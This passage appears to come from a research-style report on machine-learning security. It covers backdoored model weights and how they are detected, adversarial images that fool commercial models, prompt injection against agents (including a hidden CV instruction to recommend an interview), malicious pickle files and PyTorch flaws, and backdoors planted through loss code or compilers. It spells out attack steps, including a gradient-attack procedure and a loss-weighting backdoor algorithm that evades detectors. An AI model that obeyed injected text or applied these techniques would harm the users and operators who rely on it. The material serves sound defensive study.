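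Checking a hash or signature works well for someone who wants the original model. It doesn't help a user who wants an abliterated version or an adapter for drug research, because that user is downloading the file for its alteration. Neither check shows whether the person who made the file is honest.

Tests of the model itself might fill part of this gap. flyingpenguin points to work at Anthropic on programs that read a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to act on a backdoor. Given one case of bad behaviour and one of normal behaviour from models that Anthropic had backdoored itself, the programs scored the bad one as more suspicious over 99% of the time. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and someone inspecting a downloaded model usually doesn't.

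Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) describes properties of backdoors that could form the basis of a practical scanner. The company's November work found that advanced AI agents can spot the kind of edit that Lazarus makes. But an abrupt change to a few neurons is probably among the easier alterations to find. Training an adapter spreads its changes over many weights, which makes them harder to find, and the noise-covered edits of Choudhary and colleagues and the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are harder still.

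Red Hat instead recommends limiting what a model can do, for instance through strict rules about which network addresses it may contact. Such rules would have stopped the drug-research assistant from sending data to an unknown address, but they would not stop a coding model from writing a flaw into a program, since writing code is what it is used for.

### Whether the attacker has already won

Someone who thinks weights need no special protection could object that an attacker who can write to them already controls the server. Such an attacker can read users' data, change the model's answers before they reach users, or shut the service down. Guarding the weights would add little protection in that case.

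Much of this is right for a company that trains its own model and runs it on its own machines. An attacker has to break in before altering the weights, and ordinary security against break-ins protects them along with everything else. The weights still deserve some separate attention, because the backdoor will remain if the company reinstalls its software and changes its passwords after an attack but keeps using the altered model file.

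The objection fails where the attacker can change the weights but controls nothing else. In the attack by Lin and colleagues, the attacker is another customer on the same card, with no right to read or write the victim's memory. Disturbing a few memory cells may be the only way they can affect the victim. The attack requires a shared card, weak cells in the right places and, in the experiment, disabled error correction, so the danger is narrow. A customer can avoid it by renting a whole card or leaving error correction on.

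Downloaded models are a much broader exception. Their makers have the right to edit their own copies, and the victims install the result themselves. Paxton-Fear, AISLE's researcher and the teams at Microsoft and Purdue didn't need access to anyone else's computer to make their backdoors. A real attacker would still have to persuade people to use the model, which may be harder than altering it. But a version that refuses nothing, or one with specialised knowledge, gives people a reason to download it.

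## Experiments that attack a sound model through its inputs

Checking a hash protects a user against an altered model file, but an attacker may not need to alter the file. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), researchers made small changes to a photograph of a pizza and showed it to commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through the companies' ordinary websites. All three models described elephants, although nobody had altered their training data, code or weights.

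### How an attacker with the weights finds an adversarial example

Gradient descent changes a model's weights to reduce the loss. A white-box attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase it. The gradient they need is a list of how fast the loss changes with each number in the input. The simplest attack uses it once:

altered input = input + e × sign(gradient).

The sign is +1 or −1, so every number moves by e in whichever direction raises the loss, as in the attack on a linear model. In a deep network the gradient itself changes as the picture changes, so attackers usually make several smaller moves and recalculate the gradient each time. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use this procedure on images whose colour values run from 0 to 255:

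1. Start with a small random change to the image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for the changed image.
3. Move every colour value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8 away from the original.
5. Repeat from step 2, typically ten times or more.

A colour value of 100 ends up between 92 and 108. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising it for the right one.

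The extra rounds make the attack much more effective. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, by altering 1,000 photographs, changing each colour value by at most 16. A single large change caused errors on 49.2% of the photographs, while ten small changes within the same limit caused errors on 99.6%.

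### How much it helps to keep the weights secret

A black-box attacker can't calculate the gradient but can estimate it from the model's answers. If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can change part of the picture and see whether the score drops. Testing each colour value separately in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph would take 150,528 queries for one estimate, so practical methods change many values at once. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that the model already misclassifies and move it gradually towards the original, undoing any step that brings back the correct label. Both methods require sending the service many nearly identical pictures, which an operator can look for, limit or charge for.

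In a transfer attack, the attacker can avoid all of these queries by building the adversarial example on a different model whose weights are public. Wang and colleagues built examples on ResNet-50 and tested them unchanged on other classifiers, including VGG-16, an older network of the same general type as ResNet-50, and ViT, which has a quite different design. The table shows the share of altered images that each model got wrong.

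| Method used on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small moves | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| The same, with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

The basic method exploits quirks of ResNet-50 that other models don't share. Momentum helps by carrying over part of each earlier step, which steadies the direction. OPS, the best method in the comparison, combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image, so the final change has to work under many conditions.

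Keeping the ViT classifier's weights secret stopped more than nine in ten attacks made with the basic method, but fewer than one in ten made with OPS. A company that tested only with the basic method would therefore overestimate the protection secrecy gives. Training a classifier to resist attack protected it better than secrecy did, though it still got 60.9% of the OPS images wrong. It also got about 40% wrong under even the weakest methods, so many of its errors on the OPS images probably had little to do with the attack.

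Large commercial models are harder targets because the attacker usually wants a specific false description, not just any error. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested whether transfer attacks can produce one. They used three public versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, and altered each photograph so that CLIP would represent it similarly to an unrelated target picture and its caption. Earlier methods mostly used CLIP's final layer. Nie and colleagues used several late layers because they found that these also link pictures to words in ways that other models share.

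Making the images involved no queries to the commercial models. A language model compared each victim model's description of the altered photograph with its description of the target picture, and the attack counted as successful if the similarity score was above 0.5. When each colour value could change by at most 16, the average success rate over ten leading models was 77.1%, compared with 36.2% for an earlier method using the same three versions of CLIP. Among models with secret weights, the rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1.

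A change of 16 can leave a faint texture on smooth areas such as sky. Lowering the limit to 12 reduced the attack's success rate across six of the models from 81.4% to 67.3%, and lowering it to 8 reduced the rate to 47.7%. The altered images also made the models worse at answering ordinary questions about a picture, cutting their average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with a high level of reasoning.

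Keeping the weights secret still has some value, because the search for a single ruinous bit flip needs a copy of them, and a white-box attacker can usually fool an undefended classifier almost every time. But a company can no longer treat hidden weights as its main defence against attacks through images.

### Stickers on a real stop sign

In all these tests, the attacker controlled the exact digital values that reached the model. An attacker in the street lacks that control because distance, viewing angle, lighting and the camera all alter the picture. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which altered inputs still made models mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and misidentify people wearing glasses.

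The best-known stop-sign experiment is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). The researchers had white-box access to a classifier of American road signs. They calculated a pattern of black and white patches that would fool it in photographs taken from different distances and angles, printed the pattern as stickers and put them on a real stop sign. The classifier misclassified the stop sign as the speed limit sign they had chosen in every laboratory test photograph and in 84.8% of the tested video frames filmed from a moving car.

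The experiment shows that an attack can still work when the sign is photographed by a camera, but it doesn't measure the risk to a car on the road today. The classifier was a small network that the researchers trained themselves. A self-driving car also has to find the sign in the scene, and it can compare successive frames or consult a map that shows a stop sign at the junction. The $1.50 price in the Belfer Center report covers the tape, but not the work of designing the pattern and, in this experiment, obtaining the weights.

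### How robust the best classifiers are

The most successful defence is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the developer runs the gradient attack against the current model and then trains the model to classify the altered images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with ten rounds of attack, each training step takes nine times as much computation as usual.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares the results. Its main test uses CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs in ten classes on which Levine and Feizi tested voting. The attacker uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and may change each colour value by up to 8.

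| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 entry | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best model on the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the best model in 2024, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) still described it as the state of the art. Although the pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, the model learned from 300 million artificial images, 6,000 for every photograph in the original training set, and its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

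*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher score, 75.28%, after adding a filter to Bartoldson and colleagues' model. Wherever a value inside the network is close to its average, the filter replaces it with the average. Small changes in that range then have no effect on the output, so the gradient there is zero and an attacker has no direction to follow. When testers substituted a usable approximation for the missing gradient, accuracy under attack dropped to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the model without the filter. Any score of this kind is an upper limit, because a better attack can lower it. A certified defence does not have this problem, but the 73.71% is not certified.

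Scores are lower on harder tests. On a version with 100 classes, the best model listed on RobustBench scores 42.66% under attack and 75.22% on unaltered images. For ImageNet's larger photographs, Amini and colleagues reported 62.12% under attack, but the standard limit there lets the attacker change each colour value by only 4.

More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted equations to the results of hundreds of training runs and estimated that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times what they had used. That would take 25,000 high-end graphics processors about 3,000 years. A more efficient training method could reduce that number of operations.

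Humans score only about 90% on this test, because some of the attacks change what the picture shows. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered test images that the best model got wrong, and on average they recognised about 64% of them. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable, and some of these clearly showed a different animal or vehicle. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's accuracy under attack to 79.49%. The benchmark therefore somewhat overstates how far the model falls short of human vision, though three people from the research team are a very small sample.

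Robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. The leaderboard understates this gap because it compares the best robust model, at 93.68%, with a mediocre ordinary model, at 94.78%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with the best ordinary ones, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. By that standard, the most robust model makes more than twelve times as many mistakes. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 77.9%, and the best ordinary model reaches 91.0%. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, robust models were less accurate by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test.

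That loss might be worth accepting for an airport scanner that thousands of people have reason to fool, but probably not for an app that sorts holiday photographs. Even the scanner's operator could count on protection only against small changes spread over the whole picture, because these scores don't cover attacks that use stickers.

### Why language models obey text they should only read

An attacker needs no gradients for prompt injection and can write the malicious input in ordinary sentences. A program for recruiters, for example, might instruct a language model to judge whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and then paste in the CV. If the applicant has hidden an instruction in the document to recommend an interview, the model may follow it. This example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security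 Centre by David C, a technical director there.

Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, which begins in the same way. Suppose a school's program builds a database command by inserting whatever a visitor types between two quotation marks, as in "find the student named '…'". If the visitor types a quotation mark, the name ends early and the database treats the rest of what they typed as part of the command. This might let them read or delete every record.

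Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by using parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank where the name goes, and sends the name the visitor typed separately. The database parses the command before it reads the name, so it can't treat anything in the name as an instruction. If a visitor types a deletion command, the database searches for a student with that text as their name.

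A language model has no equivalent of the blank. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. A developer can put tags around the CV and train the model to ignore instructions between them. But the tags are tokens too, and the trained model only tends to ignore those instructions, whereas the database follows a fixed rule. David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a complete fix that may never come. Filters that look for known phrases are also weak, since an attacker can endlessly reword the same request.

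David C instead compares language models to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that can be tricked into misusing them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to design systems assuming that some injections will succeed.

### How often agents obey injected text

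Prompt injection does the most harm when it targets agents, which can send messages, move money or run programs. Two public competitions have measured how often attackers succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one with 22 agents and 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 (about 3%) got an agent to break its rules, for instance by revealing private data or making a forbidden payment. Nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not consistently safer.

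*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a later competition in which attackers had to place their instructions in material the agent would read, such as emails and documents, and keep the user from noticing. Of about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt had an independent chance of 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 200 would succeed is

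1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

At a success rate of 8.5% per attempt, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one wording often resists similar ones, while a skilled attacker learns from each failure. The competitors were trying hard to win, so these rates are little evidence of how often an agent fails in everyday use. The choice of model does matter, since the weakest model in the later competition failed 17 times as often as the strongest. Developers can therefore reduce the problem considerably, even if they can't remove it.

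### Limiting what injected text can cause

David C recommends safeguards that don't rely on the model's judgement. One simple rule is that an agent reading something from an outsider should have only that outsider's privileges. An agent that reads emails from strangers could then use only the tools a stranger could use. This is safe but restrictive, since people often want an agent so that it can act on their emails.

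David C also points to a design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, which allows more. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), they divide the work between two language models and an ordinary program. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice that Ana has emailed:

1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short plan: find Ana's latest invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
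2. The second model reads the email and extracts the two numbers. It has no access to any tools.
3. The ordinary program carries out the plan and records where each piece of information came from. Before it makes the payment, it checks a rule, such as that the account number must already be in the user's list of contacts.

If the email hides an instruction to forward the user's passwords, the instruction has no effect, because the plan contains no such step and the model that reads the email can't add one. A hidden instruction could still make the second model extract the wrong account number, so the program also needs the rule. This design restores some of the separation that protects databases, but only in the software around the models.

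On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks involving email, banking, travel and office work, the design completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Someone also has to write and update the rules, and a user asked to approve too many exceptions may stop reading them. The design also doesn't protect the content of an answer. If the user asks only for a summary of a web page, text on the page can still make the summary false.

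### Data attacks, or flaws in what the model learned?

If run-time input counts as data, the altered pizza photograph and the hidden sentence in the CV are both attacks through data, and two large bodies of evidence support the claim that data tampering is the main danger. Controlling the models' inputs would also have prevented the harm.

According to the Belfer Center report, the fault instead lies in the patterns the model learned. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this. The researchers started with random noise and used a network's gradients to change it until the network was at least 90% sure that it showed, say, a cat. The results still looked like noise to a person. They then measured the number of independent directions in which such images can vary. A CIFAR-10 image consists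 of 3,072 numbers, so the maximum is 3,072. Real photographs of one class varied in about 10 directions, while the images that an ordinary network accepted as members of a class varied in about 3,060.

The set of images the network classifies as cats therefore takes up far more of the space of possible images than real cats do, and almost any picture is a short distance from one the network would classify as a cat with high confidence. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had narrower classes, although even the most resistant network's classes varied in about 250 directions. This correlation doesn't prove that wide classes cause the weakness. But Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP, the model on which Nie and colleagues built their attack, and it would help explain why one altered image can fool models from several companies.

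The leaderboard offers a more direct test. The ordinary model and the 2018 entry are large networks of the same family, both trained on the standard CIFAR-10 photographs without extra data. Under attack, the ordinary model scores 0% and the 2018 entry scores 44%. They differ mainly in how they were trained, so the gap is hard to explain if the weakness comes from the data.

Better data can make a model more robust, which gives the data side some support. Adversarial training works by adding altered images, and later models improved partly because they had hundreds of millions of extra images. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a finding that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. But a shortage of examples is not tampering, so an agency that checked every training image for signs of interference would have found nothing wrong with the model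 that scored 0%.

How one defines "data" therefore decides which side can count most of the experiments:

| What the attacker changes | If "data" includes run-time input | If "data" means training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Data | Data |
| An image the model classifies | Data | Model |
| Text an agent reads | Data | Model |
| The model's weights | Model | Model |

Data account for three of the four kinds of attack under the broad definition and one under the narrow definition, although the measurements are the same. Vassilev and colleagues avoid the choice by listing attacks on inputs separately from both data poisoning and model poisoning, so anyone who cites their catalogue for either total has to decide whether to count those attacks as attacks on data.

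Ordinary computer security gives a reason to prefer the narrow definition. The visitor who attacks the school's database also sends only data, but programmers call SQL injection a software flaw because they fix it in the software. Almost every attack over a network consists of data that a program handles badly. If that made an attack a data attack, the claim that data are the main danger would be true of nearly all computing and would not be specific to AI.

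The broad definition also extends the claim to attacks that its usual remedy does not stop. Checking datasets and tracing their origins can catch poisoned examples, but these checks would not have changed the answer to the pizza photograph. Adversarial training changes how the model learns, and the design by Debenedetti and colleagues changes the software around it. Prompt injection fits the label "flaw in what the model learned" less well than adversarial images do, because it also comes from the decision to feed instructions and documents through one channel. Better training has made some models much more resistant to prompt injection than others, but only the people who build the agent can decide what it can do after reading a stranger's email.

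## Flaws found in the software that trains and runs models

Some of the most popular machine-learning software has had basic flaws, even in a feature its developers recommended as safe. These flaws weaken the case for securing data first, which assumes that ordinary software security already protects the code around the learning algorithm.

### Why opening a model file can run a program

To share a trained model, developers save it to a file, and another program rebuilds the model from that file. Many use pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, not just a list of weights. Python carries out these instructions in order as it loads the file.

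*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of the instructions in a pickle file can fetch a function from elsewhere on the computer, run it, or change an existing object. Harmless files need these instructions, for example to run the function that arranges a list of numbers into a table. But the instructions can also fetch the function that passes commands to the operating system. If an attacker has written the file this way, anyone who loads it runs the attacker's commands with their own access rights. The attacker could then copy that person's files, steal their passwords or install other programs.

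Unlike a poisoned checkpoint, a malicious model file can do harm even if its weights are sound, because loading it runs the attacker's code. Testing the model's answers is no protection, since an inspector has to load the file first.

Safer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store only data in a fixed layout, with no instructions for the loading program to run. A publisher can convert a model once for all its users. These formats are less flexible than pickle, and they don't protect against a backdoor in the weights or a flaw in the loading program.

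Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle-based model files, 9,544 files in total. The publishers include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and users download the most popular of these models 7.2 million times a month.

### What scans of public models have found

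Hugging Face scans uploaded files. Of the 8,859 pickle files with a valid scan result, it labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in pictures, which use a general-purpose Python function that is also useful to attackers. The researchers also inspected 685 pickle files without a valid result, and those were harmless too.

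This suggests that malicious files are rare among popular models. It is weaker evidence about obscure ones, including an attacker's new upload, which would not start with 1,000 downloads a month. The hand inspection also left out the 8,838 files labelled "safe" or "caution".

Qin and colleagues then ran three public scanners on the 706 harmless files and nine example attacks. Hugging Face uses one of the scanners, PickleScan.

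| Scanner | Share of all files it could scan | Share of scanned harmless files it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

These scanners mostly classify a file by the names of the functions it fetches. Fickling accepts only a few built-in functions, so it flags nearly every real model. The false-alarm rates might differ for ordinary files, because the researchers chose files that Hugging Face had either failed to scan or wrongly labelled "unsafe". But Hugging Face's own labels also leave users with a lot to check, since 3,019 of the 8,859 files, about a third, were not labelled "safe".

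The scanners also missed attacks. All three failed to scan seven of the nine examples, which used packaging that the scanners handled differently than the software that loads models does. ModelScan scanned the other two and marked them as harmless.

Wrongly labelling a model safe can be more dangerous than wrongly labelling it unsafe. Hugging Face runs several scanners on models and shows the most severe result. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face labelled specially crafted attack files "Safe" when they were in the Skops format, because none of the scanners supported it. Hugging Face also labelled some harmless models "Unsafe" if they came from Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and contained a type of layer that can hold custom code.

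An earlier audit, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), found a similar gap. Hugging Face's scanner flagged only 5,137 (38%) of 13,466 model files that used unsafe loading methods, mainly because it looked only for pickle and formats based on it. An attacker could have abused these files, but the figures do not show that anyone did.

Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, works out what a pickle file would do without letting it do anything risky. A language model then judges whether those actions make sense for loading a model. In tests on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious file and falsely flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers assembled the test set themselves, and attackers have not yet had much time to adapt. Prompt injection is an obvious attack to try, since the language model reads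 material from the attacker's file.

### A safety option that failed twice

An alternative to scanning a file is to load it with a program that runs only functions on an approved list. But Qin and colleagues cite a test in which one such program, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine-learning libraries, has a similar option called "weights_only", and its documentation presented loading a file this way as safe.

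In 2025 the security researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that loading a PyTorch model file could be unsafe even for people who had followed official advice and switched on a protective option. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* explains that the file could still run commands on the user's computer. The CVE number identifies the flaw in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 or 9.8 out of 10 depending on the version of the scoring system. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixed it.

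Nine months later, the same option failed again. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747*, the US government's record, describes a flaw in versions before 2.10.0 that let a malicious file corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), from a database of open-source software flaws, rates its severity at 8.8 and lists its publication date as January 27. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* credits Zhou with this discovery too.

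Neither record is evidence of an attack. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation on January 30, only three days after publication. For the 2025 flaw, Docker Scout lists an exploitation forecast score of 0.00225, which means roughly a 0.2% chance that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days.

### Unsafe code copied from one server to another

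An inference server is a program that runs a model and answers requests from users. Large models often need several processes, which exchange messages. Some servers used pickle to unpack these messages, so anyone who could send one to the receiving process could run code on the server without persuading anybody to download a malicious model.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports this flaw in inference software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft, and in the open-source servers vLLM and SGLang. Oligo's researchers traced it to programmers copying code between projects, sometimes line for line. An attacker who took over such a server might be able to read users' prompts, copy the weights or change the answers, depending on what else the server could access.

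The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the pattern to a flaw in Meta's software for its Llama models, CVE-2024-50050. Meta had already patched its own version, but the patch didn't change copies of the code in other projects. The article lists two severity scores for the flaw, 6.3 (moderate) and 9.3 (critical), so people who score flaws can disagree widely about how serious one is.

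### A backdoor in the code that computes the loss

These flaws give an attacker control of a computer, but altered code can also change what a model learns. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted backdoors by changing only the code that computes the loss. In their scenario, a company trains a model on its own trusted data but uses a software library the attacker has altered. The attacker never sees the data or the finished model.

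At each training step, the altered code does the following:

1. It computes the ordinary loss on a batch of genuine examples.
2. It copies examples in memory, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's chosen label.
3. It computes a second loss on these copies.
4. It returns a weighted sum of the two losses, and the company's own training program adjusts the weights to reduce it.

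The stored dataset never changes, so its hash stays the same. The company's unmodified gradient descent makes the attacker's changes to the weights, so the attacker doesn't have to write to them directly.

Balancing the two losses is difficult for an attacker who can't see the data. If the backdoor loss counts for too much, the model does its normal job badly and the company notices. If it counts for too little, the model doesn't learn the backdoor. The altered code therefore recalculates each loss's share during training, choosing the shares that make the combined gradient as short as possible.

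Suppose the ordinary loss has gradient (1, 0) and the backdoor loss has gradient (0, 3). If their shares are a and b, with a + b = 1, the combined gradient is (a, 3b). The combined gradient is shortest when a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, which gives (0.9, 0.3). A small step against that gradient reduces both losses at the same rate, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.3 × 3. With equal shares, the backdoor loss would fall nine times as fast as the ordinary loss.

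Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the method on several tasks:

| Normal task | Hidden behaviour | Normal accuracy, without and with the backdoor | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects | Call any picture with one altered pixel a hen | 69.1%, 68.9% | 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 95% |
| Judge film reviews | Call any review naming Ed Wood positive | 91.4%, 91.3% | 98% |
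| Count faces | Identify four chosen people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 62% |

The film-review backdoor works on any review that mentions the director, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the input. The backdoor in the face counter is more worrying despite its lower score, because it turns a fairly harmless tool into one for covert surveillance.

The altered code can also train the model to evade a particular detector by adding a third loss that penalises whatever the detector checks for. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov evaded two kinds of detector this way, and normal accuracy fell by at most 0.9 percentage points. Another defence limits the influence of individual examples and adds noise during training. It stopped a backdoor planted by poisoning 1% of a dataset's examples, but not the one planted through the loss code, which added the backdoor loss to every batch.

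A programmer who read the altered code carefully could find the attack. But in 2020, the automated tests in three of the most popular PyTorch projects checked only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contained), not its value. The attack also uses extra time and memory, but few users would notice because both vary so much with hardware and settings. Altering only a tenth of the batches can limit this extra use.

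Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose having an expert check and sign a map of all the calculations that lead from the input to the loss. The training program would compare its calculations with this map at every step, and the attacker's second loss would show up as an extra branch. This works only if the attacker can't also alter the map or the program that makes the comparison. Somebody would also have to approve a new map whenever developers changed the calculations.

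### Backdoors that appear when software speeds up a model

Before deploying a model, operators often run it through a compiler, a program that translates it into fast instructions for a particular processor. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered the widely used compiler TVM so that it added a backdoor during translation. The training data, learning code and original weights were all clean, so no check on them could have found the backdoor.

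For pictures, the trigger was a pattern of tiny colour changes in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the pattern involves 300 yes-or-no choices and would practically never occur by accident. For text, the trigger was a spacing between uses of the word "and" that the researchers did not find when they searched Wikipedia. The backdoor worked every time and did not reduce normal accuracy. In one compiled language model, it added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines, which an inspector would struggle to spot without knowing what to look for.

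An operator could run the model twice, once with slight noise added to the input, and compare the answers, but that doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise. Clifford and colleagues instead advise users of safety-critical models to reject models that someone else has compiled, and proprietary compilers whose workings they can't verify. They also want compiler developers to watch their source code more closely, even if that means supporting fewer kinds of processor.

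An attacker who has prepared a model's weights can succeed even if nobody has tampered with the compiler. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Compilers reorder calculations to save time, so a compiled model gives slightly different results from the original.

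Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, found that compiling ordinary image classifiers changed their numerical outputs by less than a millionth, too little to change any answer in their tests. They then built models that magnify such differences. When an input contains the attacker's trigger, a value inside the network falls just below a threshold in the uncompiled model and just above it in the compiled one. The later layers give the attacker's answer only when the value passes the threshold. Across six image classifiers and three unmodified compilers, the trigger worked in 96.6% to 100% of cases after compilation, and no more often than chance before it. Four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual in the uncompiled models.

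Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, which nobody had prepared for this attack. In 31 of them, they found patterns that changed the model's answer after compilation at least 80% of the time. The patterns are large, and finding them required access to the weights. An attacker with that access could probably make an ordinary adversarial example more easily. The result is stronger evidence that compilation can change a model's answers than that the attack is a practical threat.

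The method also works on language models. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered seven models with 1 to 8 billion weights so that they misbehaved only when the input contained a trigger and the operator was using a particular method to speed up the model. The attack's average success rate was 85.1% with a PyTorch compiler, 61.7% with a method that mainly changes how work is scheduled on the processor, and 95.4% with rounding the weights to 8-bit numbers. Backdoors built for the PyTorch compiler also worked 55.3% of the time on vLLM, which the researchers had not targeted.

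Fine-tuning on trusted data reduced the success of these language-model backdoors to 2% or less. It was less effective against Chen and colleagues' backdoors, whose success fell from 100% to 24% and 18% on two ten-class classifiers, where chance is 10%. In both experiments the attacker edits the weights, so checking the file's hash would stop both attacks, but not Clifford and colleagues' attack, in which the altered compiler leaves the original file unchanged.

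### What counts of vulnerabilities measure

One could test whether machine-learning code is well secured by counting its known flaws. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) reports 897 distinct CVE numbers in 350 GitHub discussions from 94 machine-learning projects. The researchers found the discussions by searching for words such as "vuln" and "threat". This method counts any flaw that someone mentions, including flaws in other software that a project uses. The discussions average more than two distinct numbers each, so some are probably lists from automated scans.

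A narrower search found far fewer flaws. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) searched the CVE catalogue for Keras and PyTorch and kept only flaws that fitted a particular kind of attack, which left seven in Keras and one in PyTorch. The PyTorch flaw takes effect while a model is running, so neither of the loading flaws that Zhou found is among the eight. The list therefore can't show that PyTorch is safer than Keras.

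Such counts also depend on who is looking for flaws. Zhou found both failures of PyTorch's loading option, and without that work the option would look safer in the catalogue than it was. AI systems are now adding to the catalogue quickly. *HoF-Bench* (2026) collects 95 flaws that AISLE's AI systems found in eight programs, including OpenSSL and curl, which much of the internet uses for secure connections and file transfers. None of the eight is machine-learning software, although machine-learning servers often use such tools. The benchmark included only projects in which AISLE had reported at least five flaws, so a project that nobody had scanned could not appear, even if its code was weak.

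A high CVE count can mean poor code, careful inspection or both. It doesn't show how many attacks took place. It also can't be used to compare the security of software with that of data, because people rarely file a CVE for a poisoned web page or a classifier that stickers can fool.

### What a patch can fix

The ease of fixing code is a good argument that it is better secured than the data. Users could remove the 2026 PyTorch flaw by updating to version 2.10.0, but no such update exists for adversarial examples or prompt injection. A software flaw may do more damage before it is fixed, but it usually creates less long-term work.

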